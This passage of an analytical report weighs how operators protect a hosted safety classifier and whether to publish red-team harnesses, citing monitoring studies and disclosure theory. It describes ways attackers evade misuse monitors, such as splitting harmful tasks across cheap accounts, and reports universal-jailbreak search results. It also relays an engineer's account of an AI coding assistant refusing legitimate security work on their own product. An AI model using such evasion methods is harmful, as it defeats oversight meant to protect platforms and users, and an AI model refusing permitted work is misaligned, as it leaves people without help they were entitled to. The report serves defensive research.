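An email address costs almost nothing, so an owner who requires only that barely raises the price of an account. Many services therefore send a code by text message, assuming that people have few phone numbers, but vendors sell numbers that exist only to receive these codes. The University of Cambridge runs an index of the prices, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to the abstract of *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that a throwaway number typically costs less than 30 US cents.

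A paid key is a password for software, linked to an account with a payment method. Under OpenAI's older scheme, a customer reached Tier 1 after paying $5, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. The operator can also use card records to connect accounts. Attackers can avoid this by buying a key from a reseller, and Infosecurity Magazine reports one grey-market sale of a Claude key for $4. This suggests that requiring payment adds dollars, rather than hundreds of dollars, to the cost of an identity, though one sale doesn't establish a market price.

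Requiring a verified identity, such as a passport, should make it harder for one person to open many accounts, because most people have only one. But people can still buy verified accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of sites that sell accounts, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts, some of which have apparently already passed China's real-name check. Another site sells trusted Google Ads accounts for £5 to €300. These prices are not for accounts with access to a safety classifier, which might have fewer sellers because they have fewer buyers.

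Under an institutional contract, the operator knows which university or company is responsible, and someone there has signed the contract. To get access, an attacker would have to infiltrate an institution, steal its key or invent a convincing organisation. The institution also has a reason to supervise its staff, since one person's misuse could end access for everyone there.

| What the owner requires | Price of one more identity | Price of 50 | What an honest user gives up |
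|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Phone number | Under $0.30 | Under $15 | A number that identifies them |
| Paid key | About $4 to $5 | $200 to $250 | Payment details |
| Verified identity | Higher, but some are for sale | Depends on the check | Identity documents and time |
| Institutional contract | No ordinary market price | Probably out of reach for most attackers | Independence from an employer or university |

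As the last column shows, stronger protection makes access harder for small, legitimate users. A two-person forum can provide an email address today, but it may never have an institution to sign for it. A contract also doesn't stop a careless customer from leaving a key in public code. If that happens, the operator has to monitor traffic to notice the change, because a list of approved customers won't reveal it.

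### How well can a service detect a search?

Rate limits only count requests, while sequence detection compares them and can find a pattern in requests that look harmless individually. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an early benchmark for sequence detection, found that attacks split into innocent-looking questions evaded detectors that checked each prompt separately. Detectors that also used earlier prompts did better, though the paper claims only that they "show promise".

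The simplest design monitors one user at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which tries to detect attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It first judges each query in a session separately. Once it has seen enough queries, it also examines how they relate to one another, and if they look like an attack, it refuses the rest of the session. This helps against an attacker with one account, but an attacker with 50 accounts can spread the queries across them.

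In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares accounts to detect cyberattacks in which someone divides a harmful task among AI agents on different accounts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had divided an operation against thirty targets in this way. The company uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions.

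An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. It compares the conversation only with the centre of each group, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would be too slow. If the request is suspicious on its own, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse. Few requests reach this last step, and the added delay is negligible for about 99 per cent of traffic.

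Brown and colleagues tested the new monitor by hiding simulated attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. When the harmless conversations outnumbered the harmful ones by ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81.1 and 87.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35 to 3.09 per cent of harmless conversations, compared with 75.0 per cent and 2.72 per cent for a standard monitor. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8 per cent of attacks and the standard one 55 per cent, and each wrongly refused something in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations.

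That is a real improvement, but the false positives are a problem. One simulated stream had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, more than the number of harmful ones. In a real service, harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred, so honest users would make up an even larger share of the people it interrupts.

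Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They could see the monitor's scores and groups. They found that an attacker could delay detection by making related requests look unrelated, and that ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts it had not been designed to find, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same prompt under different names.

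This makes the method promising for a hosted classifier, since a search for the classifier's threshold may produce thousands of similar texts. But nobody in the experiment was trying to map a moderation service, and honest traffic to one can look much the same. During a wave of spam, fifty forums may submit near-identical scam messages for checking within an hour. A monitor that treats this as a coordinated attack would block the forums when they most need the classifier.

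### Why unlinked accounts are so hard to catch

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations to show why some failures cannot be fixed with a better monitor. In one, three strangers each ask a harmless question. In the other, one person asks the same three questions from three accounts and combines the answers into something harmful. The service sees the same questions from the same accounts in both cases, so it has to respond the same way, either refusing some of the strangers or helping the attacker.

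The test used 91 harmful computer-security tasks that can be split up in this way, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. A policy was allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of the harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. All ten policies, including one that blocked nothing, failed. On the main set of tasks, the best policy within both limits still let 97.64 per cent of attacks succeed. An adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked nothing at the setting that met the limits. One policy with perfect information about what each request would provide had to refuse 22.34 per cent of the harmless requests to stop every attack.

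The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Brown and colleagues accepted more false positives, and their attackers' accounts had similarities that the monitor could detect. Sun and colleagues chose harmless requests for exactly the same things the attacker requested, which is close to the hardest case. They say that their results come from constructed traffic and don't show how common such attacks are. A search for a classifier's threshold should be easier to detect than the attacks Sun and colleagues tested if its requests resemble one another more than they resemble other users' requests.

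Authentication can help even when accounts are cheap, as long as most honest customers stay for a long time. According to the theoretical part of the paper, a new account stands out when honest users return to the same accounts. In this favourable case, an ideal monitor would have to refuse about 0.80 per cent of harmless requests to stop an attacker who gets only one attempt. When honest users also arrive on new accounts, it would have to refuse 17.54 per cent. The non-profit could therefore give a forum it has known for two years a much larger quota than one that joined yesterday.

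The advantage shrinks if attackers can try again. Sun and colleagues calculate that the attacker's success rate in the favourable case rises from zero to 37.09 per cent with two attempts and 92.10 per cent with sixteen. Each refusal helps the attacker learn what passes, without showing the service whether it refused an attacker or an honest user. The paper concludes that a service needs some extra evidence or constraint, such as reliable links between identities or a higher cost for new ones, which depends on the price of an account.

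### Coarser answers, retraining and logs

Returning labels instead of scores makes each answer less useful to an attacker, but it also stops a forum from choosing its own threshold. A forum for teenagers and a forum for crime novelists would have to accept the same one. A compromise is to send labels to everyone and scores only to customers with a contract. Yao and colleagues suggest withholding or blurring the answers to suspicious requests. This seems riskier, because an honest moderator whose requests are wrongly flagged could receive unreliable answers without knowing it.

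Retraining makes some of what an attacker has learned out of date, and it works best with a rate limit. If the non-profit replaces its classifier every 30 days and allows each account 1,000 requests a day, one account can make only 30,000 of the scammer's 200,000 requests before the classifier changes. With fifty accounts, the scammer could still make all 200,000 in four days.

A guard can also update itself without full retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that collects jailbreak prompts from the web and adds attacks it missed to its store of examples. Its average detection rate reached 0.800 after only 90 adversarial prompts, though it still missed one attack in five. An owner would also need to keep attackers from planting misleading examples in the material it learns from.

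OpenAI's moderation service is at the other extreme. In June 2026 the company's documentation still described the model it had released in September 2024, so anything an attacker had learned about the model in its first week was probably still useful. Leaving the model unchanged helps developers, who can lock in one version to keep its behaviour consistent, and researchers, who need the same text to get the same score next year. An owner who retrains often could offer a frozen version for research, but if the two versions were similar, attackers would have a fixed target too.

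None of these measures works well without logs. An operator that stores nothing can't link related accounts, detect a search for bypasses after it has ended, or collect the bypasses for retraining. But a moderation service's logs contain some of the worst things people write, and many private messages that the classifier flagged by mistake. Storing only the labels is safer for users, but it prevents monitoring that compares texts. Storing embeddings is a possible compromise, though an operator should still treat them as sensitive because they represent what people wrote.

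### What honest users pay

Rate limits often block honest users. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had upgraded to Tier 2 no longer had a daily cap, but requests still failed because of a cap of 20,000 tokens a minute. The developer preferred paying per request to spending $1,000 at once to reach Tier 5. An attacker could have opened a second account to get around the cap, but a legitimate business may be unwilling or unable to do that.

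Users who need a larger quota also depend on the owner to grant it. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for larger Perspective API quotas after February 2026, ten months before the planned end of the service.

Identity checks can drive people away. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. Its safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions for this kind of work, but according to the engineer, applying meant waiting several business days, sending a passport or other identity document, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer used open-weight models on European servers instead, and these helped confirm and fix the problem.

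This is one angry customer's account, and it concerns a general AI model rather than a safety classifier, but it illustrates a difficulty with strict checks. The engineer asks why criminals would apply for approval when they can use models without safeguards. If enough honest users also leave, the operator ends up with more paperwork and less informative logs. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues mention, may avoid some of the burden. They could in principle let someone prove that they hold one approved identity without revealing whose it is.

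Testers' work looks like abuse. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, whose first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It says that sending thousands of these through an ordinary account would trigger providers' abuse detection, so it makes agreements with providers that authorise it to send the prompts through what it calls "whitelisted" channels.

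Such agreements are a sensible remedy, but they favour large organisations. MLCommons claims that no academic benchmark maintains similar agreements. A doctoral student who wants to test a classifier may have neither the contacts nor the staff to negotiate with each provider. A classifier's owner could reduce this disadvantage by publishing a short application form, committing to reply by a fixed deadline, and naming a person who can reverse a mistaken ban.

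If the operator switches off bans and quotas for a tester using an agreed channel, the test measures only the classifier, and the whole service may be harder to attack. The operator also knows which requests belong to the test and could treat them differently. To check for this, the tester can get the operator's permission to send a small sample from an ordinary account at an undisclosed time. The exemption from bans and quotas needs an expiry date and a list of approved keys, because a key without limits would be especially valuable to an attacker.

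### A hosted copy of an open classifier

Authentication can restrict access to a hosted classifier, but it can't stop people from running their own copy if the model has been published. The University of California San Diego's Triton AI platform gives developers access to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one of the two classifiers that OpenAI published. According to Triton AI's *Safety and security*, the model does not appear in the university's public list of models, and a developer's key must include permission to use it. Each university office can write its own policy, such as one that catches requests for passwords.

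The model returns its decision and sometimes its reasoning, and the guide tells developers not to show the reasoning to users. This keeps the most revealing part of the answer from people who might want to get around the policy. The guide also recommends recording the decision without the sensitive text, having a person review decisions with serious consequences, and planning for missing or invalid answers. Leaving the sensitive text out of the records protects privacy but weakens sequence detection, which is probably a reasonable tradeoff for a university that knows who its users are.

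The key keeps strangers off the university's computers and makes each developer accountable for their requests, but it doesn't protect the classifier, because anyone can download the same file from OpenAI. Someone who has the weights can avoid every control in this section and is limited only by their own hardware. Waibl and colleagues measured another open classifier at a fifth of a second per prompt. At that speed, one machine could process all 200,000 of the scammer's requests in about 11 hours.

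## Why is an attack harness treated differently from the classifier it tests?

Developers who publish a safety classifier often withhold some of the material they attacked it with, because it can help attackers and because a test prompt loses much of its value once developers can train on it. A prompt can raise one concern without the other. If a developer has fixed a bypass that works on no other classifier, publishing it gives attackers nothing, but the developer may still want to keep it secret for testing. A bypass that works on ten classifiers today is dangerous to publish even if nobody uses it in a test.

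### The misuse argument

When used as intended, the non-profit's classifier blocks scams on a forum, while the harness gives anyone who runs it a list of scam messages that the classifier lets through. The non-profit would use that list to repair the classifier, but a scammer would send the messages. A scammer could also misuse the classifier's weights, but would first have to build a search that uses them to find such messages.

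A harness's runner can also connect to any model with a network address, so the non-profit's harness would work against classifiers whose owners had no say in its release. A classifier's weights, by contrast, mostly help someone attack that classifier or a closely related one.

The judge then picks out the attacks that worked, which would otherwise take time and some skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial AI models by the non-profit FAR.AI, checked its automated judge against human labels. The judge missed 23.6 per cent of real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. Suppose someone with no experience generates 1,000 attacks, of which 10 work. A judge with those error rates would pick out about 8 of the 10, along with 23 failures. The user would have to read 31 results instead of 1,000, and wouldn't need to understand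 why any of the attacks worked.

This help matters most when the target is a chatbot, because someone has to read its replies. With a classifier, the attacker can already see from the label whether a message passed, so the judge only has to check that the message still means what the attacker wanted.

Anyone can use a published attack on the day it appears, but developers respond at different speeds. Suppose ten developers share a weakness, and each has an 80 per cent chance of fixing it within a month. If they work independently, the chance that all ten have fixed it by then is only about 11 per cent. Until the last one does, attackers can switch to a target that is still vulnerable. Forums that run a downloaded classifier may never install the fix.

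### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security experts like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to explain when each is right. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

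| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The case for open source assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to other people. When one of these assumptions is false, secrecy may be more useful than its critics admit.

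Secrecy works best when attackers get one attempt, learn little from it and don't share what they learn. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but that person's friends will walk around it. Hackers usually have the opposite conditions, since they can probe a firewall thousands of times and post the results online.

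A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it exists, but one who falls into a pit discovers it. Similarly, a classifier that blocks a post immediately reveals something each time, while one that quietly sends the post to a human moderator reveals much less. By Swire's reasoning, an owner therefore has more reason to hide a classifier that only monitors than one that visibly blocks.

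The model also helps explain why owners treat a classifier and an attack archive differently. Swire concludes that disclosure does more for defenders when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no authority can make them adopt a fix. These conditions fit the forums that might want the non-profit's classifier. The non-profit doesn't know most of them, so it can only reach them by publishing. Usually only the few developers whose classifiers are affected can repair a bypass, and the non-profit can write to them privately.

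The difficulty is estimating how much attackers would learn. The security specialist Adam Shostack pointed out in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that Swire's model uses only high and low rankings, not numbers. He warned that a defender who underestimates what attackers are learning will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. An owner who holds back a bypass is betting that attackers won't find it soon, usually with little evidence of how long they will take.

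### Who can use what the owner publishes

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break Swire's two questions into smaller ones. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from one another, and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many extra people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how expensive it would be to spread.

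Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Some releases extend this zone to less skilled people. For example, ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw may require almost no expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who run other people's attack programs.

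A release can contain several kinds of knowledge, and each helps a different range of attackers. A written account of a classifier's weakness helps attackers who can write messages that exploit it. An attacker model also helps people who couldn't write the messages but can run the software. An archive of working bypasses helps anyone who can copy and paste. The more convenient a harness is, the more it helps the least skilled attackers, but a volunteer moderator with no security training needs that same convenience.

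The ratings below come from applying both accounts to the classifier and to each part of the harness. They are judgements, since neither account includes measurements.

| Item | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Closest case in Swire's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | High against the same classifier or a close relative, otherwise low | High for platforms that can't build their own | Information sharing or open source |
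| Runner | Low, because it is ordinary testing code | Moderate, because it saves work | Open source |
| Seed prompts copied from public sources | Low | Low to moderate | Public domain |
| Judge | Low to moderate | High for anyone who has to score many results | Open source |
| Attacker model | High for people who can't write attacks | High for owners without a red team | Information sharing |
| Archive of working bypasses | High | High for affected developers, low for most others | Military |

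An adversarial test suite could fall almost anywhere in this table, depending on whether its prompts still work and against which systems. The archive's classification also depends on who receives it. If the non-profit sends it only to the affected developers, it mostly helps defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe analyze only the security effects of publishing research, leaving out other benefits such as scientific progress and public oversight. An archive that is slightly more useful to attackers than to defenders might therefore still be worth publishing if, for instance, it shows that a company has misreported its error rates.

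### What published exploits did to attackers and defenders

People in software security have argued about the same question for decades and have collected some data. Someone who finds a flaw can tell everyone at once (full disclosure) or first tell the vendor and security firms privately. Ransbotham and Mitra (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared the two approaches using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

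After full disclosure, attackers adopted a flaw sooner and used it against a larger share of the firms. The effect was greater when people reported many flaws, which suggests that attackers exploit times when security staff are busy. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both methods. Ransbotham and Mitra write in their summary for LSE Business Review that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, and they infer that defenders had installed countermeasures faster and that attackers had moved on.

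This supports neither side completely. Full disclosure seems to have made attacks happen earlier without adding more, so whether it did harm depends on what defenders could do in the early weeks. A large company may install a fix within days, while a small one may remain exposed to all the early attacks. Ransbotham and Mitra also warn that weaker and poorer groups may suffer more of the harm.

Data on exploit code, the software that carries out an attack, are less favourable to publication. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited, fewer than 3 per cent of the more than 17,000 published that year. Attackers had the momentum over defenders for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code had appeared before the vendor's patch. According to the security company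 Duo's news site, the report also found that public exploit code gave attackers a 47-day head start, although defenders got some benefit from having the code early.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) concludes that releasing an exploit before the patch harms defenders, because exploitation then begins 98 days earlier on average. This finding supports waiting for the patch, but it is not evidence that people should never publish exploit code.

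Three caveats apply to the 98-day figure. When it announced the earlier volume, Kenna Security (2020) acknowledged that published code might speed up the detection of attacks rather than the attacks themselves, since it helps antivirus companies recognise them. People may also write exploit code first for the flaws that attackers most want, which attackers might have used early anyway. Finally, Kenna Security sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

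These studies also count attacks on individual flaws, whereas a red-team harness is more like Metasploit, an open-source framework that packages many exploits behind one interface. None of the three studies measures who adopts such frameworks, or whether they lead to attacks by people who would not otherwise have attacked. The misuse argument depends most on this missing evidence, because its strongest claim is about unskilled users.

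### Where the comparison with software breaks down

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, disclosure often works for software because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Fixes for classifiers are less complete. Anthropic's retraining made later attacks much less successful but also produced more false positives, whereas a browser patch doesn't normally make the browser block legitimate pages.

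A software flaw usually belongs to one product, and the vendor can fix it for everyone. An attack on a classifier may exploit a weakness that many models learned from similar data. In that case, there is no single vendor to notify and no shared patch, so each developer has to train its own model to resist the attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with mechanical locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple, completely effective remedy was to abandon master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A bypass for a widely downloaded classifier is similar because the owner cannot recall the copies. However, forums that use the classifier can still install a new version, which is far cheaper than changing every lock in a hotel.

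The comparison with software may be too pessimistic for a hosted classifier, because its operator can replace it for every user at once. The 98-day figure comes from software that thousands of organisations each have to patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. If they can do so within days, publishing after the fix should do much less harm than one would expect from the exploit data.

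Shevlane and Dafoe expected publishing AI research to do net harm in a significant fraction of cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reasoning also applies only partly to classifiers. A classifier's owner can retrain it, so it is probably easier to fix than a social habit, though probably harder than an ordinary program.

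Defenders may also fail to notice an attack. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, raised this objection to Swire's comparison between computers and physical places, asking Swire whether he would know if someone had hacked him that day, or if someone had stolen his chair (Aitel, 2004). Someone who runs a harness against a private copy of a classifier leaves no trace, and the bypass it finds may produce an ordinary-looking message that nobody reports. An owner therefore can't assume that an unpublished attack is unused because it doesn't appear in the logs.

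### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, comes closest to directly measuring what a harness adds to public knowledge. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and developed a few themselves. They wrote software to combine the techniques and tested the combinations on leading AI models with whatever safeguards the companies had placed on them, so they were testing whole systems rather than separate classifiers.

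The team drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million valid ones, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the team tried each combination on 8 requests in a subject, then on 24 others if it worked on at least half, and finally on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one subject.

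| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives the last two costs as estimates of the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists, not as what the team spent. A thousand failures can't prove that no combination works, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. The team also left out methods that adapt to the target's answers, such as the one that got past Anthropic's classifiers. A model that withstood these tests could still fail against a more patient attacker.

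The random search supports the claim that a harness can replace skill. The software assembled attacks from random combinations, and an automated judge identified the successes. About 1 in 16 combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and 1 in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the reported costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else they show relative difficulty, not an absolute price. The report doesn't estimate the cost of building a similar harness, so readers can't tell how much protection FAR.AI gains by keeping its own private.

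The expert's knowledge of which techniques to combine is also worth protecting, because a public list of techniques doesn't include it. The expert's combinations and the random ones drew on the same techniques, but the expert's succeeded 77 per cent of the time on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3 per cent for the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The expert mostly hit the same weak subjects as the random search, but each attempt was 12 to 26 times as likely to succeed.

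FAR.AI's publication choices fit this finding. The public report describes the kinds of technique, how the team combined and scored them, the judge's error rates and each model's results. It leaves out operational details of the successful attacks, and a chart of the most and least useful techniques labels them with numbers instead of names. The launch post directs readers to the leaderboard, the proposed minimum standard and the technical report, but doesn't offer the toolkit. FAR.AI gave the affected companies an unredacted report before publication. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version.

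Outsiders can therefore learn which models failed and roughly how the team tested them, but they can't rerun the test exactly. Convenient attack software can spread widely once it is public. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes a packaged tool for removing safeguards from open-weight models. By its creator's count, the tool has produced more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads.

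### Is the material already public?

One objection to withholding a harness is that attackers already have what they need. Shvets (2026) catalogued attacks on language models from 932 public studies, all from 2023 onwards. FAR.AI says a simple search could turn up the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. Replying to Shostack, Swire also accepted that there is less reason for secrecy if attackers need only adequate information, because they can work out the rest by trial and error.

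The objection is convincing for well-known techniques and simple seed prompts, but much weaker for tested combinations. Companies patch against widely circulated prompts, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to be less effective and adapted most of what they found. The expert's results also show that two people with the same public list can have very different success.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a related argument, that one owner's restraint is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a new attack, which can stay private if everyone who finds it chooses not to publish it. It is less useful for a technique that has circulated for years, because no decision by the field could make it private again.

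### Defenders without a red team

Withholding a harness also hurts defenders who can't build their own, such as a two-person forum. If the forum installs a classifier and has no way to attack it, it has to rely on the developer's error rates, which may have been measured on a different kind of text. Large companies can build their own harnesses, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that such companies are the defenders most likely to discover an attack independently.

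Shvets sorted attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique and found that three leading public test frameworks covered at most a quarter of them. Some whole categories of attack had no standard test, even though researchers had published successful attacks in them. Attackers can read that research, so defenders who rely on public frameworks may be behind them in these areas.

Software companies have generally accepted this argument for attack code. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful active attacks. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware or exploits, because it considers such code educational and a net benefit to security. A similar rule for AI would allow most harness code but exclude an archive of bypasses that people were using in live attacks.

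But a small defender doesn't need everything in the harness. A forum choosing between two classifiers needs a varied set of attacks that shows which is better, and older attacks may be enough for that. A new bypass that defeats both is less useful to the forum, because it can't retrain either classifier. It could respond by lowering the threshold or adding a human check, but it would need only a general warning to do that. The case for giving small defenders a runner, a judge and known attacks is therefore much stronger than the case for giving them the archive.

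### Does secrecy favour large firms?

If only large developers have good attack tools, they can improve their classifiers faster than small competitors and decide which of their weaknesses the public hears about. In his 2001 draft, Swire predicts that companies with monopoly power will hide more about their systems than is good for society, and adds that government agencies have similar incentives because they don't face competition. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire (2006) treats the effects on security and on competition as largely independent reasons for disclosing or withholding information.

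A company can therefore cite misuse sincerely and still benefit from the secrecy. Outsiders can't see its motives, but they can see whom it shares its findings with. A bypass that also works on a competitor's classifier endangers the competitor's users, so a company that cares about misuse should tell the competitor, while one that mainly wants an advantage would keep quiet. FAR.AI does well by this test because it shared its unredacted report with the companies whose models it had ranked lowest. However, as a non-profit that sells no competing model, it had less to lose by sharing.

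Sharing by request can still leave people out. FAR.AI's list names large developers and includes "established security researchers", but a doctoral student or a volunteer moderator may not qualify. Even a policy that aims only to prevent misuse can therefore leave the biggest companies best informed, unless the owner also considers applicants without a reputation or an institution.

### Where the two tools overlap

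The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a harness's attack material, but it hardly applies to the rest of the code, which is most of the harness and is harmless. If the non-profit removes the seed prompts, the attacker model and the archive, a general testing program remains. Like the public framework *Inspect*, it could also check a chatbot's answers to geography questions. If the non-profit withheld this program, a competent attacker could write a replacement in perhaps a few days, and probably less with an AI coding assistant.

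A classifier can also help an attacker by serving as the judge in the attacker's harness. The attacker can record a success whenever the classifier gives a reply the "prohibited" label, which a defender would use to block it. For example, a scammer could use the non-profit's scam classifier to find which of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are usable scams.

Attackers can also use a classifier to select what will get past it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news. When Grover's developers removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as one reason against making a detection system freely available. By their reasoning, publishing a classifier can create a misuse risk even if its owner keeps the harness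 private.

Publishing a classifier does little to help an attacker judge chatbot replies, because general models can already do that. FAR.AI scored replies with GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model. It rated its harmful requests with three open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, because commercial models often refused to rate them. The classifier's weights are much more valuable to an attacker as a practice target, because no general model separates allowed from prohibited text in exactly the same way.

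The non-profit could measure the combined effect before releasing anything. It could give a volunteer with no red-teaming experience only the classifier's weights and count the working bypasses they find in a day. It could then repeat the trial with new volunteers, adding the runner, then the judge, and finally the attacker model. If the count barely changes until the attacker model is added, the non-profit has little reason to withhold the earlier parts. If the volunteer with only the weights finds dozens of bypasses, keeping the harness private protects much less than the non-profit might think.

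## What do developers and researchers publish, and what do they hold back?

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must answer a checklist question about safeguards for risky data and models. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the accepted papers, so readers can see what the builders of attack tools say they release and withhold.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

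*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) prints the NeurIPS question on safeguards in full above its answer. The question asks whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer Yes, No or N/A, which here means that the paper poses no such risks, and justify their answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters for high-risk models, but accepts that many papers need no safeguards.

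The question covers attack archives, which are data, and attacker models, but it doesn't mention code. A team that releases only a harness's code could therefore answer N/A in good faith, even if the code can produce hundreds of working attacks. The guidance on the NeurIPS website in April 2026 was narrower still, because its main question covered only models. A team might also answer N/A because its techniques are already public. That is reasonable for a list of old techniques, but FAR.AI's tests showed that it is much less reasonable for combinations that an expert has chosen and tested.

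Authors fill in the NeurIPS checklist themselves. According to the instructions reproduced in *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025), NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. Yes is generally preferable to No, but No or N/A is not normally a reason for rejection, so an honest No should do little harm to a paper's chances.

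Reviewers have limited means of checking a Yes. They aren't required to read supplementary material, and both Yu and colleagues and Diao and colleagues describe their safeguards in an appendix. If a reviewer suspects an ethical problem, an ethics committee comments on the paper. The committee can't reject it, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, according to the NeurIPS handbook (2026). *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial of an AI assistant that vetted papers against the checklist and showed its results only to the submitting authors.

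A Yes can also mean different things. Diao and colleagues answered Yes to a separate question about open access to data and code, and explained that they would release both on publication. Yu and colleagues answered Yes to the same question while withholding their attacker model. Both teams explain what they mean, so neither answer is dishonest, but counting the Yes answers alone would be misleading. The answers show each team's stated policy, and checking whether a team followed it would require opening the repository or applying for the restricted files.

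In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to control the release of high-risk models, for example by making users accept a code of conduct, and expects anyone who exposes a security weakness to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. NeurIPS also asks authors to make code, weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can examine them. Authors writing about an attacker model can't fully satisfy the requests for both control and access. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language-processing conferences, also mentions gated release as a possible safeguard.

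### Four release policies

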